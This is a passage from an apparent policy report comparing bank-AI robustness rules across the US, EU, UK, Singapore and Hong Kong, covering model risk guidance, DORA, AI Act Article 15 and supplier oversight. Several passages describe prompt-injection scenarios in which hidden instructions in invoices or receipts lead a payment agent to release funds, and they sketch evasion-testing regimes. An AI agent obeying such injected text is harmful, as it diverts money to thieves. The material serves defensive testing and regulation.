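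Losing the passages on robustness matters less than it seems, because in 2011 the agencies addressed unusual markets and unstable calculations and did not mention attackers. The sensitivity analysis they described checks whether small changes in a model's inputs produce unexpectedly large changes in its output. A bank could run this check with random changes and still miss a targeted attack such as DeepFool, which hid far more defaults than noise did in the peer-to-peer lending study.

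Banks can also run attack tests under the new guidance, because its list of possible tests is open-ended and validation still covers a model's reliability and limitations. But the guidance no longer includes a sentence about robustness that examiners could cite when asking for such tests.

The definition of a model in the 2026 guidance causes a more practical problem, because it excludes software that follows fixed rules without any statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. At the fictional bank, the new fraud model failed because of a fixed rule that counted payments over one hour. Validators who kept strictly to the definition would have tested the tree ensemble but not the rule that thieves could get around. Validators should test the whole decision, whichever parts count as a model.

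The guidance excludes generative AI and agents because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are supposed to determine the controls for them through their general risk management. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, such as most credit and fraud models.

In April the agencies also promised to issue "in the near future" a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI. They were still planning it in May, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). It had apparently not appeared by 2 December, since the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists no such request up to that date.

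### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which gives its examiners a framework for generative AI and agents. "Super Intelligence" is the government's new term for AI in general, so the framework covers ordinary chatbots as well as the most advanced agents.

The framework sets no expectations for banks. The OCC doesn't expect them to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). A bank can still use it to learn what an examiner may ask. Its sixteen components fall under six pillars, with human controls and cybersecurity each appearing twice. The questions in the last column are illustrative and don't come from the OCC.

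| Pillar | Components | Possible question about an agent that pays invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Permitted use | May it change a supplier's account number? |
| Risk | Risk classification | Can the bank reverse a wrong payment? |
| Control | Human controls, model risk management, data, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity | Which payments need a person's approval? |
| Oversight | Accountability, human controls, performance monitoring, reporting | Who answers for its mistakes? |
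| Resilience | Operational resilience, cybersecurity | Can staff switch it off and still pay suppliers? |
| Assurance | Testing, documentation, suppliers, internal audit and independent challenge | Has anyone outside the development team attacked it? |

The OCC suggests that the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how much the use matters, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework contains no requirements, so it doesn't oblige a bank to run any particular simulated attack or meet any limit. The OCC also suggests that cybersecurity controls may cover the integrity of data and models, and that a bank may treat an agent's permissions and tools as part of the attack surface. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Rare events matter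 for prompt injection because a single successful attack can send a payment to a thief even when average performance is excellent.

The framework also brings back some of what the April guidance left out. According to Morrison Foerster, certain principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for the newer systems, with adjustments for models that change often or give different answers to the same question.

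Banks may assign each use of AI to a risk tier according to its possible consequences, how much authority the AI has and how closely people supervise it. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

Morrison Foerster lists other factors a bank could consider, including whether it can reverse the decision and how sensitive the data are. The list omits how easily an outsider can influence the system's input. One payment agent might read only forms that the bank's staff fill in, while another with the same powers reads email from anyone. The second is much easier to attack, but a bank that used only the listed factors could put both in the same tier. It would be better to add a factor for who can write the text the agent reads.

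Banks that want more detail can use the Treasury's framework and assign each of its control objectives to a named person. NIST's general AI risk framework is voluntary and divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. A bank that uses either framework still has to choose its own test attacks and limits.

Many smaller banks answer to state examiners as well. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that in September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. These materials could matter a great deal to a bank with $5 billion in assets, which the April guidance mostly leaves to its own practices.

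### Does AI need a risk category of its own?

The OCC tells its examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and it doesn't require banks to define a separate appetite for AI risk. Its reasoning starts with the harm, so a loan that goes bad is a credit loss whether a person, a scorecard or an AI agent approved it. In the OCC's view, AI can create or change risks within the existing categories, and banks should manage them there.

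One weakness can cause losses in several risk categories. Suppose a bank uses the same language model to pay invoices, approve claims and review money-laundering alerts. Each department estimates that a prompt injection could cost it $400,000, but the bank reports only risks above $500,000 to the board. The directors would not be told about the combined $1.2 million exposure to one model. The OCC replies in part that its framework can help link AI risks across categories, but says banks need not total them. A bank can solve this problem without a new category by listing every system that uses the same model and adding up the possible losses.

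The OCC also holds that consequences matter more than technical sophistication. This is a convincing guide to how much testing a system needs, but it doesn't help a bank choose the tests, which depend on the technology. For example, a payment agent built on a language model can follow an instruction hidden in an invoice, while a rules-based agent with the same payment limit can't.

The most disputed part of the OCC's case is its claim that banks can manage AI by extending their existing controls. The American Banker article objects that SR 11-7 assumed individual models with named owners, whereas agents work in chains, where one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input. It accepts that the old framework fitted language models badly, but criticises the regulators for removing it without a replacement. It also cites a finding that a single compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions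 within four hours, but without details of the test, that figure is weak evidence about banks.

Stanley (2026) writes in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that the regulators have signalled that the technology is changing too quickly for definitive guidance to be practical, but that banks still have to deal with the risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need. A bank can also close the gap in ownership itself by naming one person who answers for the whole chain. The OCC's November framework covers accountability and inventories, but it is a guide for examiners and does not require banks to name anyone.

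Examiners may also be unable to do much about a weakness they find. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC raised the standard for supervisory warnings to focus on material financial risks instead of process and paperwork, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. An examiner who discovers that a bank has never tested its payment agent against attacks might find it hard to prove a material risk before any money is lost. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop the new policies because of AI-related threats, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, as Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

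Examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people who said that regulators were increasing their scrutiny of AI.

The OCC is probably right that a new category would add little. A bank could create one, write policies for it and still never test its agent by attacking it. But the existing categories don't require this test either, and since April no federal guidance on model risk has called for evidence of robustness.

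### Models that the bank cannot inspect

A bank that buys a fraud score or rents a language model usually can't see how it works, and the supplier may change it at any time. The bank still answers for the decisions it makes with them. In September 2026 the federal agencies proposed new guidance on suppliers. Banks would remain liable for what suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). In November the OCC announced an extension of the comment period, so the proposal is not yet final.

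The bank may not deal directly with the company that made the model. It might buy an agent from a software firm, which rents a language model from an AI developer, which runs it on another company's computers. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) records that banks want regulators to clarify how far down such a chain a bank must supervise.

In their 2011 model guidance, the agencies told banks to require evidence from suppliers about a model's design and the results of the suppliers' own tests. The 2026 version acknowledges that suppliers may withhold code, data and methods, but banks are still expected to develop an understanding of the model. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the new approach to validating bought models as "streamlined". The 2026 guidance doesn't apply to generative models, although these are often the hardest to inspect.

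A contract with a supplier can give the bank notice of updates, a fixed version of the product, permission to attack the product in tests, and prompt notice of incidents at other customers. Without that permission, the supplier might treat the tests as misuse and close the bank's account. US guidance on suppliers, unlike EU law, doesn't require these terms, so a small bank may have to accept whatever the supplier offers.

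Compensation from suppliers and insurers is a weak safeguard. According to the American Banker article, suppliers' contracts cap their liability at 12 months of fees, and since January 2026 insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. If a bank pays $300,000 a year for an agent that sends $2 million to thieves, the bank could recover at most $300,000 from the supplier.

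Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of that month (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start work before they know which standards to check against.

A bank could learn from an audit whether the developer tests each version before release and whether anyone can block a version that fails. The bank has no practical way to find this out for itself. But an auditor who examines a developer's controls won't know which tools the bank has given its agent or what the bank's invoices look like. The agreement also doesn't cover the many smaller firms that adapt these companies' models and sell them to banks. Before relying on an audit, a bank should ask which model version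 it covered, what attacks the auditor or developer tried and how many succeeded.

The 2011 guidance suggested that banks rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking when they can't see inside a model. Benchmarking means comparing the model with another one. For example, a lender could score 500 old applications with both a supplier's credit model and a simple model of its own. The largest disagreements would show the lender which applications to investigate, even if neither model is right.

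The lender can detect an unannounced update by sending the supplier the same 500 applications every month. If the formula hasn't changed, the scores should be identical, so any difference is a reason to call the supplier.

The bank has to choose an alarm level for the daily test messages suggested earlier for language models, because the answers can vary even without an update. Suppose it sends its agent 100 different prompt injections a day, drawn at random from a large collection, and about 1% normally succeed. If it raises an alarm whenever four or more succeed, it will get a false alarm about once every 55 days. If an update raises the success rate to 5%, the bank has a 74% chance of noticing on the first day. These tests should run on a copy of the agent that can't move real money but has the same model, instructions and permissions as the live one.

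A bank that detects a harmful update needs a fallback. In 2011 the agencies told banks to plan for the loss of a supplier's model, but the 2026 guidance has no such passage. For a payment agent, the fallback might be a queue of invoices that staff clear by hand. If the agent handles 1,000 invoices a day and staff can clear only 200, the bank has to decide beforehand which suppliers to pay first. It should also test the fallback for a day before it needs it.

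## Requirements in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Asia

European Union (EU) law names poisoning and evasion attacks, but the duty to guard against them starts only in December 2027 and doesn't cover fraud models. Regulators in Britain, Singapore and Hong Kong rely mostly on general principles, which apply to more systems but usually let the firm choose its tests.

### The EU's AI Act

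The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. In finance, these are systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, or assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Car insurance, trading and loans to companies fall outside the category. The Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud, and it doesn't count a face check that only confirms a customer's identity as high-risk.

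The fraud exemption makes more sense given the Act's aim of protecting people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A wrongly refused mortgage can affect a family for years, while a wrongly blocked payment may take one phone call to fix. But the exemption means the requirements don't apply to the models that criminals have the most reason to attack.

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. Its main provisions are:

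- **Accuracy:** the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must state the accuracy and how it measured it in the instructions for use.
- **Robustness:** the system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. If it keeps learning after release, the provider must address feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.
- **Cybersecurity:** the system must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality.

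It is unclear whether an applicant who inflates their income is an unauthorised third party under Article 15. The lender invited the application and the applicant hasn't broken into anything, but a false income is an input designed to make the model err. A lender should assume that the article covers such applicants, because they are the most likely attackers of a credit model.

Article 9 also requires testing the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. A lender might decide, for example, that at most 10% of borrowers who later defaulted should be able to gain approval by changing answers the lender doesn't verify. The Act sets no such figure, so another lender could choose 30% and argue that this was appropriate.

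The provider keeps signed test reports and other technical documents as evidence. For credit and insurance systems, it assesses its own compliance, without an outside laboratory. A bank's supervisor will normally also enforce the Act at that bank. The supervisor can demand the documents, order repairs to the system or take it off the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a bank with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million.

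### A later start and late standards

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, moved the date for credit and insurance systems to 2 December 2027. The main reason was late technical standards, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The law's recitals, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also mention delays in setting up national authorities.

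A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply. Without the standards, "appropriate" has no agreed meaning. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that they are meant to turn the legal requirements into concrete processes. A standard written for every industry may still leave a lender to define its own feasible set and attack budget.

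Cooley notes that a system lawfully on the market before the deadline can stay there without meeting the duties, provided its design does not materially change. A lender that launches a credit model in November 2027 and retrains it every month on new data could argue that the design has stayed the same. The exception could then cover many of the updates that most need testing.

The 2026 law also treats a high-risk system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices. This doesn't apply to Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements.

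### DORA and the banking rules

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment firms and most other financial companies in the EU. It covers all their computer systems, including fraud models and agents. At least once a year, all but the smallest firms must test every system that supports a critical or important function, using testers independent of the people responsible for that system. The largest firms must also undergo the threat-led tests described earlier.

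DORA lists suitable tests, including vulnerability scans, source-code reviews, performance tests and penetration tests. None of these is specifically designed to change a model's decisions. The list also includes scenario-based tests, so a supervisor could ask for a scenario in which thieves evade the fraud model. However, a bank could complete a full programme without testing such a scenario.

The reporting rules have a similar gap. Banks must report major incidents that compromise the security of their networks and information systems. A thief who gets past a fraud model by spreading payments over several hours has arguably not compromised that security, because the payments arrived through the normal channel and the software worked as designed. The supervisor might therefore never learn of a weakness that cost the bank millions.

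DORA does more to control the risks from suppliers. A bank remains fully responsible for what it buys, and for important services its contract must include service targets, audit rights, help during incidents and an exit plan. The supplier must also take part in threat-led tests and give notice of developments that might materially affect its ability to provide the service. An update that makes a language model easier to trick might not qualify, because the service keeps running. National authorities can order a bank to fix breaches and can impose penalties, while EU supervisors directly oversee the technology suppliers they designate as critical.

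The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, compared the AI Act with banking and payments law in 2025, focusing on credit scoring. It found no significant contradictions and no immediate need for new guidelines, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector*. For example, the AI Act's duties to monitor systems, keep logs and report incidents complement existing duties on risk management, record-keeping and reporting under DORA, according to Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*.

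A bank can meet some of the AI Act's duties, including most of those on quality management, by following the banking rules on governance. Article 15 has no such exception for banks. The EBA's finding therefore means that a bank can follow both sets of rules, not that its existing tests satisfy Article 15.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no AI law like the EU's. For banks, the closest equivalent is *Model risk management principles for banks*, known as SS1/23, from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. It covers all their models, not just the ones they use for capital.

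SS1/23 has five principles, on identifying and ranking models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage when a model performs poorly. Developers should show that a model works as intended and find the conditions in which it doesn't. SS1/23 doesn't mention poisoning, evasion or prompt injection, so a validator could judge a credit model robust after testing it only with random noise.

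The UK definition of a model includes outputs in words, so a bank would find it hard to argue that it excludes language models, but the American guidance excludes generative AI. UK banks should also consider extending their model controls to fixed rules that are complex and materially affect decisions. A limit of three payments an hour is probably not complex enough, so it might not be reviewed in the UK either.

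A bank shows how it meets SS1/23 through its list of models, its validation reports and an assessment of its own practices. It should also make sure that any model it buys has been validated to the same standard as its own. One named senior manager is responsible for the whole system, and the Prudential Regulation Authority can question that person, commission an outside review or require the bank to hold more capital. SS1/23 sets expectations rather than binding rules, so failing to run a particular test is not automatically a breach.

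The FCA also relies on rules that predate current AI systems, such as the duty to seek good outcomes for consumers. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised this approach. It warned that the resulting uncertainty could increase risks to consumers and the financial system, according to Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026). It wanted the Treasury to bring major AI and cloud companies under direct supervision as "critical third parties" by the end of the year. It also asked the FCA for practical guidance by then, including on who is accountable for harm caused by AI, according to Lewis Silkin's *Treasury Select Committee says that current approach to AI in financial services* (2026).

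The committee published the replies on 16 April. The Treasury agreed that safe adoption of AI offers significant opportunities, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Breeden defended the Bank's record, as described earlier. The FCA published its examples of good and poor practice in October, within the committee's deadline. The committee was right that existing rules leave firms uncertain, but its main proposals concern market shocks, suppliers and consumers. They don't specify how strong an attack a bank's fraud model should withstand.

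### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that firms should meet Sections 3 and 4 from October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by October 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* describes Sections 3 and 4 as covering oversight and risk management systems, and Sections 5 and 6 as covering the firm's own capabilities and controls throughout an AI system's life. Those controls include testing, so the sections most relevant to robustness have the later deadline.

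Under the guidelines, firms should apply the controls in proportion to their risks. In the consultation draft, a system's risk depended on its impact, its complexity and how far the firm relies on it. The law firm Conventus Law considered the draft less prescriptive than the AI Act but detailed enough to require a major effort from firms. MAS also said generative AI and agents bring new dangers such as prompt injection, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*.

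Earlier MAS work gives a better idea of the evidence a supervisor might want. In December 2024 MAS published *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), a review of banks' practices. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted MAS artificial intelligence model risk management observations for financial institutions*, the tests in the review include sensitivity analysis, stress tests, checks on subgroups and adversarial simulations. For bought models, MAS suggested that banks run their own tests to compensate for what they can't see inside, as Mondaq's *Managing Artificial Intelligence* explains. These observations and suggestions don't oblige a bank to run any particular test.

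Under new guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), firms remain accountable for AI that others develop or operate for them, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). Breaking MAS guidelines is not an offence in itself, but MAS can consider it when assessing how risky a firm is.

AI agents may get more specific rules. Lim (2026) reports in *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* that MAS began working with the industry on such safeguards in July. Tan reports that MAS will consult firms in 2027 on what further guidance they need.

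### Hong Kong

Hong Kong's regulators have addressed AI in a series of circulars. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) issued principles in November 2019 that cover banks' use of AI in general and call for validation before launch, continuing review, cybersecurity and oversight of suppliers. An August 2024 circular on generative AI and consumers adds that a person should stay involved in decisions in the early stages of use. A bank's evidence of compliance is its own records, which HKMA supervisors can examine. If they are dissatisfied, they can demand changes.

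The Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), which regulates brokers and fund managers, went further in November 2024 with a circular on generative AI language models. The SFC lists attacks on the models as a risk and expects firms to carry out periodic adversarial testing where practicable. For high-risk uses, such as investment advice, a firm should also check whether the model still answers reliably when a prompt is reworded, and have a person review answers before they reach a client. The SFC can take a breach into account when deciding whether a firm is still fit to hold a licence. The circular doesn't set a number of attacks or an acceptable success rate, so a broker could count 20 crude prompt injections as a test.

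### One fraud system in four places

Suppose a banking group buys a card-fraud model from a software company and adds an agent built on a rented language model. The agent reads customers' messages and receipts, and can release payments that the fraud model has blocked. The group uses the system at its subsidiaries in Frankfurt, London, Singapore and Hong Kong. A thief could attack it by tailoring fraudulent payments so that the fraud model accepts them, or by sending the agent a receipt with a hidden instruction.

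| Place | The fraud model | The agent | Attack test required by name in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Exempt from the AI Act's high-risk duties; DORA security tests | The same, as long as it only handles suspected fraud | No |
| London | Independent validation, if SS1/23 applies to the subsidiary | Probably the same | No |
| Singapore | New guidelines not yet in effect; testing controls due by October 2028 | The same, with more guidance possible | No |
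| Hong Kong | Validation and continuing review | The same, with a person involved at first | No for the bank; yes, where practicable, for a broker |

The group could comply everywhere without trying to get a stolen-card payment past the system. Its penetration testers and validators could do their jobs well and still miss the hidden instruction. But if the group's Hong Kong brokerage used a similar agent to answer clients, the SFC would expect adversarial testing.

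EU payments law limits fraud losses but doesn't require an attack test. Banks may skip the usual two-step customer check on some online card payments of up to €100 if their fraud rate is no higher than 0.13% of the money spent, and on some of up to €250 if it is no higher than 0.06%. A bank that exceeds a limit for two quarters in a row must stop skipping the check. This gives banks a direct incentive to prevent fraud, but they lose the exemption only after months of losses, and the fraud rate doesn't show how the thieves got through.

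The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing to find "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms to society. A receipt that tricks one bank's agent into releasing $150 is unlikely to count as a systemic risk.

A small change to the system would bring it under Article 15. If the Frankfurt subsidiary let the agent use the fraud score to set customers' credit limits, the system would be assessing creditworthiness and would count as high-risk from December 2027. The subsidiary would probably become its legal provider, because it had changed the system's purpose. The original supplier would then have to share documents, disclose known weaknesses and give access for testing. But the 2026 law exempts a supplier that has clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. Many suppliers will surely add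 such a clause to their contracts, so a bank should check its contract before putting a bought model to a new use.

If the group also sold the system to other banks, it would become a technology supplier. EU customers would need DORA's contract terms, and British customers would want evidence of validation. A certificate from the group could not replace the customers' own tests, because what an attacker can feasibly do differs between countries. For example, a thief who has only card details may fail the two-step check on a German website but face no such check on a foreign one.

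The sensible approach is to build one set of attacks and run it with local payment rules, languages and permissions. Each supervisor could see the same evidence and the results for its own country. This would go beyond what any of the four supervisors requires of the group's banks, but testing four versions of one system separately would cost more and could leave the same weakness in all of them.

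### Naming threats or relying on principles

The best argument for naming threats in law is that it makes missing tests easy to spot. If the law names evasion, a supervisor can ask a lender for the results of its evasion tests and expect it to have them. Under a general duty to be robust, the lender can submit results from tests with noise or a mild recession, and the supervisor has to argue that these are not enough. Naming a threat also gives the lender's validator a reason to insist on the test when the business wants to launch a model.

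The best argument for principles is that attacks and products change faster than laws. Article 15 does not mention prompt injection, although its phrase about inputs designed to make a model err can probably be read to include it. Listing specific attacks can also encourage firms to test only for those. Principles apply to fraud models, agents and future products, and no one has to decide first whether a use is high-risk. Tan reports strong support for this approach among respondents to the MAS consultation, though many of them presumably preferred to avoid detailed rules.

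Guidance has less of a speed advantage over legislation than it appears to. The EU's 2026 amendments came into force about eight months after they were proposed. MAS took almost eleven months to finalise its guidelines, and firms have two more years to put the testing controls in place. Regulators can also name threats without an act of parliament. The SFC did so in a circular, which it can replace without new legislation.

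It is better to name the threats for systems that attackers can easily reach, but the list belongs in guidance that a regulator can update quickly. A rule's scope matters at least as much as whether it names threats. Article 15 describes attacks in more detail than SS1/23 does, but a German fraud model is exempt from Article 15, while a British one may receive an independent review of its weaknesses. Neither document sets a limit on how many thefts a model may miss before the bank has to stop using it.
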